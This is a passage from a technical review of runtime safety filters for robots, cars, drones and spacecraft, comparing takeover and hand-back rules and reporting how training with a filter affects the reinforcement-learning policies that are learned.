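| Fast, 1.5 m/s | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 0.964 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 0.967 m | 2.5 s |

With both backups, the task policy could stray 12 percent further on average than with the fast one alone. The comparison with the slow backup is harder to interpret because the task policy also drove the robot more slowly in those trials. Even with both backups, takeovers happened well short of the 1-metre limit, but the robot needed most of the remaining space to turn round.

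The extra room was harder to use on the real robot, because the calculations had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. In the simulation above, the filter needed to predict the task policy's motion only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. On the real robot, one-step prediction let the robot stray as far as 11.4 metres. With ten steps, the robot never broke the limit in more than 40 interventions with either backup alone, but it did in 3 of 43 with the combination. With 15 steps, it stayed within the limit in every arrangement and never strayed more than 0.69 metres, but it no longer strayed further with the combination than with the fast backup alone. Predicting further ahead makes the filter switch earlier, which removed some of the room that the second backup had added.

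Most of the computing happens in advance. Certifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, or roughly 40 hours for the 24 settings the researchers tried. While driving, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, well within the 50 milliseconds available. In three runs on an urban test route with a neural network as the task policy, a backup briefly took over about once per run, not counting takeovers caused by jumps in the path at its start and end. There was no run with a single backup on the same route for comparison, so this doesn't show how many takeovers the method avoided.

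### A racing filter that takes tyre grip as an input

The braking example has a close counterpart in racing, where the safe region depends on how well the tyres grip. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) built one filter for many tracks and levels of grip in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They trained a neural network to estimate *V*, the smallest distance to the edge of the track that the best possible driver could guarantee over the next 12 seconds against the worst disturbances. Its inputs include the shape of the track ahead, the car's motion and the friction coefficient, which ranges from 0.4 on a slippery surface to 2.0. The filter treats a state as safe if the estimate is positive. Because the network only approximates *V*, a positive estimate does not prove that the state is safe.

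At each step the filter considers 129 commands, including the driver's own. It keeps those that satisfy

*V*(next state) ≥ max{(1 − 3Δ*t*) *V*(current state), 0}

where Δ*t* is how far ahead it predicts, in seconds. It then applies the remaining command closest to the driver's. If no command satisfies the condition, a learned recovery policy takes over.

#### What a wrong grip value does

Sahin and colleagues tested nine levels of true grip against nine assumed levels, from 0.52 to 1.32, with 30 simulated trials for each of the 81 combinations. The task policy was a racing controller that they had deliberately tuned to drive too fast and leave the track. Whenever the assumed grip was correct, the filter kept the car on the track in all 30 trials, and errors of about 0.10 did no harm. Larger errors did. With a true grip of 0.92, the results were:

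| Error in assumed grip | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|
| 0.30 too low | about 90% |
| 0.20 too low | 40% |
| Correct | 0% |
| 0.20 too high | 43% |
| 0.30 too high | about 90% |

The filter took over on 92 percent of steps at the most pessimistic setting and 60 percent at the most optimistic. An optimistic filter intervenes too little because it overestimates the car's grip.

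The failures from pessimistic estimates are more surprising, since underestimating the brakes in the wall example slowed the car but never made it unsafe. With steering, however, Sahin and colleagues explain that commands meant for a slippery surface can take the car off the track when there is more grip than the filter assumes. A likely reason is that the same steering angle then turns the car more sharply. Assuming low grip is therefore not a worst case the way assuming weak brakes is, and it can reduce both performance and safety.

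On slippery surfaces, overestimating grip was still worse than underestimating it. When the true grip was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent when assuming 0.52.

#### What caution about grip costs

A more reliable way to be cautious is to consider a range of grip values that includes the true one. Sahin and colleagues evaluated the network across grip values within 10 percent of the assumed one and used the lowest value of *V*. The next table compares this with using the correct grip alone, on 11 tracks not seen in training. Neither version had a violation. The second column gives results for a separate filter trained only for a grip of 0.92.

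| True grip | Violations, filter trained only for 0.92 | Speed, correct grip | Speed, 10% band | Takeovers, correct grip | Takeovers, 10% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 5.32 m/s | 5.15 m/s | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 8.93 m/s | 8.21 m/s | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 13.07 m/s | 12.66 m/s | 74.2% | 72.3% |
| 1.2 | 43.3% | 14.96 m/s | 14.87 m/s | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| 1.6 | 53.3% | 16.84 m/s | 16.75 m/s | 70.4% | 73.7% |
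| 2.0 | 53.3% | 18.91 m/s | 18.61 m/s | 69.9% | 75.9% |

The band lowered the average speed by between 0.5 and 8 percent. This is close to the experiment missing from Goodall and Belardinelli's study, because only the margin changed while the network, task policy and tracks stayed the same. It suggests that a modest margin can reduce speed only slightly, though the loss was largest at a grip of 0.6. Lower speed again did not always come with more takeovers, since the band reduced both at a grip of 0.92.

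Using one network for every level of grip also reduced speed only slightly. On tracks from the network's training set, average speed was 0.7 to 2 percent lower than with filters trained separately for each level. None of these comparisons includes the best safe driver, so they show only how the filters perform relative to each other, and the full size of J1 − J2 remains unknown.

#### The full-size car

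Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor on a dry test surface. The car stayed inside in every session, at speeds up to 20.8 metres per second and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter modified 84.1 percent of the driver's commands while the car was moving. It modified 99 percent of commands where *V* was close to zero and 15 percent in the tenth of states with the highest *V*.

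The filter often reversed the driver's steering near the boundary. When it intervened there, the applied steering was in the driver's direction only 12 to 37 percent of the time. The takeover rate stayed between 81 and 94 percent on both straights and bends, but the corrections to the drive force were about twice as large in the tightest corners as on the straights.

The overall figure of 84.1 percent is a poor measure of conservatism, because the driver was trying to leave the corridor and most of those commands may have needed correction. The drop from 99 to 15 percent is more informative, since it shows that the filter mostly did not intervene when there was room. The remaining 15 percent probably comes from the limit on how quickly *V* may fall, which can block a sudden swerve even far from the edge.

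The car also stayed inside when the researchers set the assumed grip to 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 on a surface with a grip of 0.92. Errors of about this size had been harmless in simulation. The runs could not show how caution affects the takeover rate, because the rate differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives at the same setting, but by only 4 between the settings of 0.80 and 0.92.

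To measure performance, the researchers replaced the driver with an autonomous racing controller and timed ten laps with each version of the filter. On an oval, the car averaged 18.43 seconds with a network trained on the test site's layouts, 18.08 with one not trained on them, and 17.85 with one adjusted using data from the site. The fastest average was 3.1 percent lower than the slowest. On a second, bean-shaped course, the first two networks differed by 0.08 seconds. The researchers timed no laps without a filter, so the effect of using a filter on lap time is unknown.

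This remedy needs a powerful graphics processor in the car, precise satellite positioning and an estimate of grip accurate to about 0.10. The safety requirement is also lenient. Only the car's centre of gravity must stay inside the corridor, so the wheels on one side may cross the line. Requiring the whole car to stay inside would shrink the safe region further.

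## When the backup takes over and when it hands control back

Even with a large certified set, a filter can reduce task performance unnecessarily by taking over when the task policy was about to act safely, or by keeping control after the danger has passed. How often this happens depends on the takeover rule, the time between checks and the hand-back rule.

### Safety judged along the backup's path

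The MPS check simulates the backup from the next state to see whether the backup could keep the machine safe from there. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and describe it as a common source of conservatism. Because the check doesn't evaluate the task policy's own safety, the backup can take over even when the task policy would have remained perfectly safe.

Suppose a robot takes 4 seconds to cross a road, and a truck will reach the crossing 4.5 seconds after the robot sets out. The backup drives the robot back to its starting kerb at the same speed, and holds it still once it is on either kerb. If the robot turns back after *t* seconds, it needs another *t* seconds to return, so the backup can clear the road in time only if *t* is at most 2.25. MPS therefore turns the robot round just over halfway across, although the robot would have reached the far kerb half a second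 before the truck arrived. If a truck comes every 4.5 seconds, the robot never gets across.

The DMPS planner would not help, since it may visit only states from which the plain backup can recover. Under both filters, the last part of the crossing lies outside the certified set, so the loss is part of J1 − J2 and more training cannot recover it. A backup that moved to the nearer kerb would solve the problem, as would a filter that detected that the robot will soon be safe if it keeps going.

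### Searching for a later switch

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced *gatekeeper*, a filter that does this. Like MPS, it simulates a path on which the task policy acts for a time *T*_S and then the backup acts for a time *T*_B. The path is valid if it stays safe throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. MPS tries only one switching time, a single control step Δ*t*, while gatekeeper tries many, up to a search horizon *T*_H, and keeps the longest valid one. The task policy stays in control if any switching time above zero is valid; otherwise the backup acts.

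When the robot sets out across the road, switching times of up to 2.25 seconds or at least 4 seconds are valid. Switching times in between would leave the robot in the truck's path. With a long enough horizon, gatekeeper finds the 4-second switch and lets the robot cross.

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by their *filter-inactive sets*, the states in which a filter leaves the task policy's command unchanged. Let V(*T*_S) be the set of states from which the path with switching time *T*_S is valid. Then

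I_MPS = V(Δ*t*)

I_gatekeeper = the union of V(*T*_S) over all *T*_S with 0 < *T*_S ≤ *T*_H

If the search horizon is at least one control step, Δ*t* is one of the switching times in the union. Every state in I_MPS is therefore in I_gatekeeper too, so gatekeeper lets the task policy run wherever MPS does. It may also do so in other states, such as the last part of the road.

The third filter, Backup CBF, is a correcting filter. It simulates the backup from the current state, measures the safety margin at points along that path, and changes the command just enough to keep any of these margins from shrinking too fast. Kim and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for it. If Backup CBF leaves the command unchanged in a state and in all nearby states of its certified set, gatekeeper leaves it unchanged in that state too. This may not hold for states on the edge of the region where Backup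 CBF leaves the command unchanged.

Both results compare the filters in the same state at a single check. They do not prove that gatekeeper takes over less often during a whole episode, because different decisions lead the machine to different states.

### The hallway and the highway

Kim and colleagues, who include one of gatekeeper's inventors, compared whole episodes in the simulated hallway and highway tasks from the first section. Each result is an average over five trials with different starting conditions.

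| Filter | Task policy in control, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Task policy in control, highway | Reached the goal, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | Yes |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | Yes |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | Yes |

The hallway problem is a variant of the road-crossing problem. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears where it started after each pass. Under MPS and Backup CBF, the robot retreated to the side pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Under gatekeeper, it sheltered there during the first pass, then left and reached the goal. That one retreat was useful, so a good takeover rule still allows some takeovers.

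On the highway, the task policy followed a clear lane at 10 metres per second. The backup was to change to an empty lane on the far side of a lane occupied by a moving vehicle. MPS and Backup CBF changed lanes anyway, because their checks depended on whether the lane change would remain possible. Under gatekeeper, the task policy drove the whole way, which shows that it would have been safe in these trials without a filter. MPS had therefore replaced its command unnecessarily 32.5 percent of the time.

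The longer search doesn't have to take more time if the switching times are tested in parallel. In the hallway, a version of gatekeeper that does this took 1.30 milliseconds per decision, compared with 10.86 for the original gatekeeper and 1.31 for MPS.

In both tasks, the task policy was a conventional controller that did not learn. A trained policy might have reached the goal under MPS, for instance by leaving the pocket at a better moment, unless the certified set ruled out every route to it. The percentages therefore apply only to these controllers, and with five trials per task they are weak evidence of how often such situations arise elsewhere.

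### What the later switch depends on

Gatekeeper must search far enough ahead to find the safe way across. On the road, the robot is 1.75 seconds from the far kerb when it can no longer turn back safely, so the horizon must be at least that long. With a one-second horizon, gatekeeper would turn the robot round exactly as MPS does. Kim and colleagues warn that a short horizon or widely spaced switching times can make the two filters behave almost identically.

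A longer search also requires longer predictions. In the hallway, the search horizon was 10 seconds and the backup part of the simulated path lasted 12, so gatekeeper needed forecasts of the obstacle's motion up to 22 seconds ahead. MPS needed little more than 12 seconds. Forecasts 22 seconds ahead would be far less reliable for a real pedestrian or driver than for a simulated obstacle moving at constant speed.

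Gatekeeper has a further drawback that the inclusion proof does not cover. Under MPS, the backup can rescue the robot from every state it reaches, whatever the task policy does next. Under gatekeeper, once the robot has passed the 2.25-second point, the backup can no longer take it back in time. The robot is then safe only if it carries on to the far kerb as predicted. If the task policy stalls in the middle of the road, the backup cannot help. The filter must therefore be able to predict the task policy's behaviour, which is easier for a planned route than for a human pilot.

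The version of gatekeeper in Agrawal and Panagou (2025), *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, stores the whole verified path, and the machine follows it until the filter has verified a new one. A sudden change in the planned path then does no harm. The machine must still be able to follow the stored path accurately, and the obstacles must move as forecast.

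All three filters in the comparison also inherit the faults of their backup. If the backup can recover the machine from only a few states, there may be no valid switching time, no matter how long the filter searches.

### Choosing the switch by its cost

Switching to the backup earlier than safety requires can improve task performance. An aircraft that stays on its planned route until the last safe moment may have to make a long detour that an earlier turn would have avoided. The original gatekeeper always kept the task policy in control for as long as possible, but Agrawal and Panagou let the designer choose the switching time that minimises a cost function.

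They define a running cost *L* that is zero while the machine follows its plan and positive when it deviates. The path matches the plan until the switch at time *t*_s, so its total cost up to the end of the planning horizon *t*_H is

B = ∫ *L* d*t*, from *t*_s to *t*_H

Since no path can cost less than zero, the chosen path can cost at most B more than the best safe path over the same horizon that ends within the backup's reach. B is more practical than recovery regret because the filter can calculate it while the machine runs, without knowing the best achievable return. However, the bound may be loose, because part of B is unavoidable if every safe path has to leave the plan, and because leaving the plan does not always reduce the return.

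Agrawal and Panagou tested gatekeeper on three simulated aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The aircraft could not slow below 80 percent of their top speed, so instead of stopping them, the backup steered each follower onto the leader's route, which a planner had already checked. Of the methods compared, only gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the zones. Its deviations from the planned formation were similar to those of a full trajectory optimiser, and it used 3.6 seconds of computing time, compared with 303 seconds for the optimiser.

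A correcting filter based on control barrier functions strayed further from the plan because it slowed the aircraft down. It also pushed the leader off a route that was already safe, because the leader was approaching the edge of a zone faster than the filter allowed the margin to shrink. This intervention was also needless, but it was caused by that limit rather than by a simulated backup. The comparison is somewhat unfair to correcting filters in general, because this filter's functions may not have been valid barrier functions for aircraft with such tight limits.

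Agrawal and Panagou did not require the aircraft to avoid each other, and they left out disturbances. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) reports flights in which small quadcopters followed paths that a computer had worked out beforehand, because frequent replanning on board was too demanding. The flights showed that the aircraft could follow the paths but did not show that the filter could choose them in real time.

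### How the time between checks limits speed

A filter that checks the machine only at intervals has to allow for what might happen before the next check. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots that generates the code for switching between a task controller and a backup. Its monitor runs once every Δ seconds, so the backup takes over if any sequence of commands could take the machine out of the safe region within 2Δ.

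The monitor checks two intervals ahead so that the backup has time to act. If it checked only one interval ahead, a machine that passed could reach the edge of the safe region by the next check, leaving the backup no time to run. With two intervals, the machine is still at least Δ seconds from the edge at the next check.

The look-ahead limits how fast the machine can go. Take the car from the previous section, 16 metres from a wall with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared. If it travels at a constant speed *v* for a look-ahead of τ seconds and then brakes, it stops in time only if

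*v*τ + *v*²/16 ≤ 16

The limit is 16 metres per second with no look-ahead, 14.5 with a look-ahead of 0.2 seconds, and 9.9 with a look-ahead of one second. SOTER makes no assumption about the task controller's commands, so it would also have to allow for acceleration during the look-ahead. The last column of the table includes this acceleration for an engine that can add 4 metres per second squared.

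| Time between checks | Look-ahead | Speed limit at constant speed | Speed limit with possible acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 14.5 m/s | 13.7 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 12.5 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 s | 9.9 m/s | 6.8 m/s |

Checking twice a second instead of ten times roughly halves the permitted speed if the car might accelerate. Even at constant speed, a one-second look-ahead lowers the limit by 38 percent, compared with 29 percent for assuming the brakes are half as strong as they are. A faster computer could therefore raise the limit more here than better knowledge of the brakes.

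Desai and colleagues point out that the monitor could be more precise if it considered only the commands the task controller would actually give, but the safety proof would then depend on knowing how that controller behaves. The choice between MPS and gatekeeper involves the same tradeoff. A filter can intervene less if it can predict the task policy, but its guarantee then depends on the prediction being accurate.

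In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone exploring a walled square. When the monitor looked ahead to check the next two points on the drone's route instead of one, the drone stayed further from the walls.

Looking further ahead makes SOTER more cautious but the gatekeeper filter more permissive. SOTER takes over if any possible future within its look-ahead is unsafe, so a longer look-ahead makes a takeover more likely. Gatekeeper needs only one valid switching time, and it is more likely to find one when it searches further ahead.

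### What SOTER cost a drone

Desai and colleagues measured how long a drone took to fly a course through four points among obstacles. The task controller alone averaged 10 seconds but could hit the obstacles. The backup alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. Using both thus took 40 percent longer than using the task controller alone, but it added only 4 seconds, compared with 14 for the backup alone. Some of those 4 seconds may have been needed to avoid the obstacles, but nobody measured the fastest safe flight.

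In a separate test, a simulated drone patrolled a city for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The backup took over 109 times, roughly once an hour, and the task controller was in control more than 96 percent of the time. Desai and colleagues conclude that the filter did not sacrifice overall performance, but the 96 percent figure alone cannot establish this because they do not report how long the patrols would have taken without the filter.

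The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup program soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes. Without one, a designer could use a longer look-ahead to allow for the delay, but this would slow the drone.

### When to hand control back

Because the takeover rule keeps the machine safe, the hand-back rule can be chosen mainly for performance, provided the machine is back in a state that passes the takeover check. MPS has no separate hand-back rule. It returns control as soon as one of the task policy's actions passes the check, so the task policy may trigger another takeover at the next step.

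SOTER hands control back to the task controller only when the machine is in an inner region of the safe set. From there, no sequence of commands can make the machine unsafe within 2Δ, so the task controller keeps control for at least one interval. The backup must also be able to bring the machine from any safe state to the inner region in finite time, or the task controller might never regain control.

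The programmer chooses the size of the inner region. Desai and colleagues note that a small region keeps the backup in control longer, while a large one can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. For obstacles, they made the drone's inner region as large as the rule allows, including every state that passed the takeover check. For the battery, the backup landed the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and it kept control until the charge was above 85 percent. A lower threshold would have returned the drone to work sooner but made it land more often.

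The time lost to a wider gap between takeover and hand-back depends on whether the danger persists. Suppose the task policy approaches an obstacle at 1 metre per second and the backup retreats at 0.5. Each retreat takes 1 second with a gap of half a metre and 4 seconds with a gap of 2 metres. If the obstacle has moved away in the meantime, the wider gap wastes 3 more seconds. If it stays and the task policy keeps heading for it, the robot spends two-thirds of its time under the backup with either gap, but switches a quarter as often with the wider one.

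#### Waiting for a fixed time

A timer is the simplest way to prevent rapid switching. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used one on an earlier version of their delivery robot, with the same 1-metre limit. They simulated about 1.2 million recoveries. The slowest from a state in the certified set took 12.45 seconds, so the backup kept control for at least that long after every takeover, even if the robot recovered sooner.

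They tested the arrangement on a gently curving track and on one with square corners, with 30 simulated runs for each controller and track.

| Controller | Average speed, curved track | Average speed, square track | Largest distance from path, square track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned task policy alone | 0.544 m/s | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Backup alone | 0.498 m/s | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Task policy with backup | 0.543 m/s | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
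| Standard path follower, no backup | 0.995 m/s | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

The filter barely reduced performance on the curved track, because the task policy hardly ever triggered it. On the square track, the robot drove almost exactly as slowly as it did under the backup alone. The timer is a likely reason. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 6.2 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. A takeover at one corner therefore lasted most of the way to the next.

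The last row shows that the robot could have driven faster and stayed within the limit. A standard path follower went almost twice as fast and never strayed more than 0.734 metres, though without a proof that it would always stay within the limit. Most of the speed lost on the square track was therefore probably avoidable. Jäger and colleagues attribute the loss to the timer, their cautious estimate of the safe region and their simple backup, but did not test these causes separately. They suggest replacing the timer with a minimum average time between switches, so that some takeovers can be short.

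#### Waiting for a safe enough state

In the 2026 design described in the previous section, Jäger and colleagues replaced the timer with a condition on the robot's state. If the ellipsoid in which a recovery ends is *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *c*, the backup hands back control once

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ α*c*

The ratio α sets the size of the inner region. For example, an α of 0.25 gives an ellipsoid half as wide in every direction. When a robot recovers quickly, it now gets its task policy back quickly. Recoveries averaged under 3 seconds in simulation, although the backups were also faster than the one in the 2025 study.

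Other designs choose the inner region so that the backup cannot take over again too soon. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, the filter calculates λ, the most the safety margin *h* could fall in one step. The backup takes over when *h* falls below λ and hands control back when *h* rises above *m*λ. If λ stays the same, at least *m* steps must pass before the next takeover.

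Assuming the margin will shrink as fast as possible can keep the backup in control for a long time. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses the margin's current rate of change. Suppose the margin is changing by 0.1 per step but could change by 0.5. With *m* = 10, this rule hands back control at a margin of 1, whereas the worst-case rule would wait for 5. The backup may have to take over again within ten steps, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

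The *m*-step rule worked well in a simulated flock of 15 robots. The robots spent an average of 2.47 percent of their time under the backup. The flock settled into formation after about 18 seconds, compared with 40 without the filter, apparently because the filter prevented near-collisions. In a simulated power network, however, the task controller let the voltage rise towards its limit, the backup brought it down, and control went back to the task controller. The voltage stayed within its limits, but the rule did not prevent it from jumping when control switched. Each of these results comes from a single simulation.

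### Blending the two commands

A designer can avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands, as the drone filter in the previous section does. Switching is the special case in which the task policy's weight is always 1 or 0. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) argue that intermediate weights are better where sudden changes do harm. In their example, a pacemaker's two controllers set heart rates of 65 and 120 beats per minute, and a jump from one to the other could make the patient dizzy.

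Researchers tested blending on a small remote-controlled car. The task policy was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other controller was a program that followed the lane markings. A learning algorithm chose the weights, and was rewarded for driving fast near the centre of the track and penalised for leaving it. It gave the neural network a weight of about 0.95 on straights and 0.80 in bends. The blended car left the track 60 percent less often than the neural network alone and drove faster, at about 0.4 metres per second.

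Running both controllers and choosing the weights raised the time per decision from about 80 to 130 milliseconds. Ramakrishna and colleagues calculated the car's top safe speed by dividing 0.09 metres, the distance within which it had to react, by the decision time. The extra computing therefore lowered the limit from 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second. The lower limit was still above the speeds in their tests, but it would matter for a faster car.

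Blending in this form gives no safety guarantee. If the task policy steers left round a pillar and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight into the pillar. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for limits that a machine may occasionally break at a penalty. The lane-following program also left the track when it drove alone, so the experiment shows that two imperfect controllers can do better together, but not that blending preserves the safety of a trusted controller.

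Singletary and colleagues' drone filter blends more cautiously, because the backup dominates when the drone has little room left. But the backup also starts to influence the drone before it is needed. Agrawal and Panagou therefore prefer switching, which lets the machine follow its plan exactly until the backup takes over.

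## What takeovers during training do to the policy that is learned

If a task policy trains with the filter running, every takeover becomes part of its training data. This affects J3 − J4, the return lost because the policy has not learned to make the best use of its filter. Earlier experiments suggested that policies meant to run with a filter should also train with one. Researchers still disagree about whether takeovers make learning easier or harder, and about how much it matters if the policy comes to rely on them.

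### Fewer wasted crashes

An untrained policy acts almost at random, so much of its early experience comes from crashes and the states that follow them. A filter keeps it in states that a good policy would also visit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that their simulated drone broke a limit on 82.8 percent of training steps without a filter, compared with 0.22 percent when they filtered its actions, penalised corrections and started every episode from a safe state.

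Filtering and safe starts also cut the steps needed to pass a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so training probably took about twice as long. A more detailed simulator, whose steps were already slow, ran only about 14 percent slower with the filter.

A policy can also learn to rely less on the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a learned planner for a drifting car. The filter corrected the planner heavily at first and less as training went on, and the planner learned faster and earned more reward than one without a filter. The opposite trend appeared in the MPS runs where takeovers became more frequent.

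### Less variety and misplaced credit

Takeovers also narrow what the policy experiences. In the earlier example of action aliasing, a correcting filter turned every acceleration above −0.2 into −0.2. A policy that samples accelerations around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would exceed that cap about two-thirds of the time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that correcting filters over-explore the boundary of the safe actions in this way, while a fixed backup repeats its own action. Replacing blocked actions with random safe ones spreads exploration more evenly.

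A takeover also raises the question of which action should get the credit. A learning algorithm stores each action with its reward and the state that followed, but after a takeover there are two actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record the step:

| What the algorithm stores | Main effect |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Treats the filter as part of the machine |
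| The proposed action, with a penalty | Also discourages takeovers |
| The executed action | Gives credit to what the machine really did |
| Both, with the penalty on the proposed action | Gives two lessons from one step |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using the executed action to train the network that estimates returns. Otherwise the network attributes outcomes to actions the machine never took. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that on-policy algorithms, such as PPO, must store the proposed action instead, because they assume that their data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, can learn from another controller's actions.

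A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a policy picks accelerations from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each stored action *a*, an on-policy update moves the mean in proportion to

A(*a* − μ)/σ²

where A is positive if the outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. Take μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and an executed action of −0.2. The factor multiplying A is −17.5, compared with about 5 in size for a typical action of the policy's own. If the outcome was disappointing, A is negative and the update pushes the mean *up*, towards even less safe proposals. PPO limits the size of each update, but many updates in the same direction can still carry the policy a long way.

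Storing the proposed action avoids this problem but can make the policy rely on the filter. An unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the action the filter substitutes for it, so the reward does not train the policy to propose the safe action itself.

### An experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested these effects by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 configurations. They used PPO and SAC on three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from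 the target to 0.24 at 20 metres.

The docking tasks used four filters, which either switched to a backup or corrected the command, and either used a precomputed boundary or simulated the backup. The pendulum had only a switching filter that simulated its backup. The study compared five training arrangements:

- no filter and no safety penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
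- a filter, with no penalty for takeovers
- a filter, with a penalty for each takeover
- a filter, with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one

The pendulum runs omitted the violation penalty. Hamilton and colleagues then tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table shows how often PPO agents docked successfully in three of the arrangements, first with the filter on and then with it off.

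| Task and filter | No filter, violation penalty | Filter, no penalty | Filter, takeover penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, precomputed | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| 2D, switching, simulated | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| 2D, correcting, precomputed | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| 2D, correcting, simulated | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
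| 3D, switching, precomputed | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| 3D, switching, simulated | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| 3D, correcting, precomputed | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| 3D, correcting, simulated | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |

#### Signs of dependence

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it does much worse once the filter is off. With the switching filter that simulated its backup, unpenalised agents in 2D docking scored 0.92 with the filter on and 0.34 with it off. Penalised agents in 3D docking scored 0.89 with the filter on and 0.92 with it off. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether dependence develops.

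Some of the drop may not come from training under a filter. Agents that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on the same 2D task. Without the filter, both groups broke the speed limit on about 145 steps per episode. Both had learned to fly too fast, and the filter slowed them down whether or not they had trained with it.

The penalty worked best where it almost eliminated takeovers. With the switching filter that simulated its backup controller, the penalty cut takeovers from 153 per episode to almost none in 3D, and the agents docked well without the filter. In 2D, the penalty cut takeovers only from 137 to 108 per episode, and success still fell from 0.73 to 0.46 when the filter was off.

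PPO agents that stored the executed action docked in at most 3 percent of trials in each of the eight docking arrangements. In 2D, the precomputed switching filter took over from these agents at nearly every step, and its average correction was about 14 times as large as for agents that stored the proposed action. This is consistent with updates that push the policy away from the filter's action.

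#### The ranking and its limits

Hamilton and colleagues ranked the training arrangements mainly by how well the agents performed without a filter. Training with no filter and a violation penalty came first because it was the most consistent. Training with a filter and a takeover penalty came second, although it often did better under PPO. Among the filters, they preferred the precomputed switching filter. They suggest that a switching filter gives the agent more varied experience because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a correcting filter guides the agent to success sooner.

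The ranking changes if the filter stays on. In 2D docking, the unpenalised agents then had the highest average success, 0.92 across the four filters, compared with 0.87 for penalised agents and 0.76 for those trained without a filter. Under the two correcting filters, the unpenalised agents also averaged only about 330 steps, while agents trained without a filter took more than 750. A craft that starts 125 metres out and flies exactly at the speed limit needs about 310 steps, so the unpenalised agents had apparently learned to push up to the limit and rely on the filter to keep them from exceeding it.

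This did not work in three dimensions. Excluding the last row of the table, the unpenalised agents averaged 0.59 with the filter on, compared with 0.90 for penalised agents and 0.86 for those trained without a filter. In the last row, the filter intervened at every step and stopped almost all agents from docking, however they were trained, including agents that succeeded 80 percent of the time without it.

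Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Agents in the "no filter, violation penalty" column trained without a filter, so the column's four 2D rows appear to repeat the same training, but success with the filter off ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. The largest drops among unpenalised agents, of more than 70 points, are too big to be due to chance, but the preference for one filter type is less certain.

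The study provides little evidence about SAC. In 2D docking, no SAC arrangement succeeded in more than 6 percent of trials, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind. On the pendulum, nearly every arrangement earned between 980 and 990 points out of 1,000 with either algorithm. The exception was PPO with executed actions, which earned 851 with the filter and 307 without it.

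#### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues also criticise how the field tests safe learning methods. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some gave easier starting states only to the safe method or tuned only that method's settings. Others made the unfiltered agent keep learning after an unrecoverable failure, such as a crash. Many reported results from only one random seed. When they corrected for the inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

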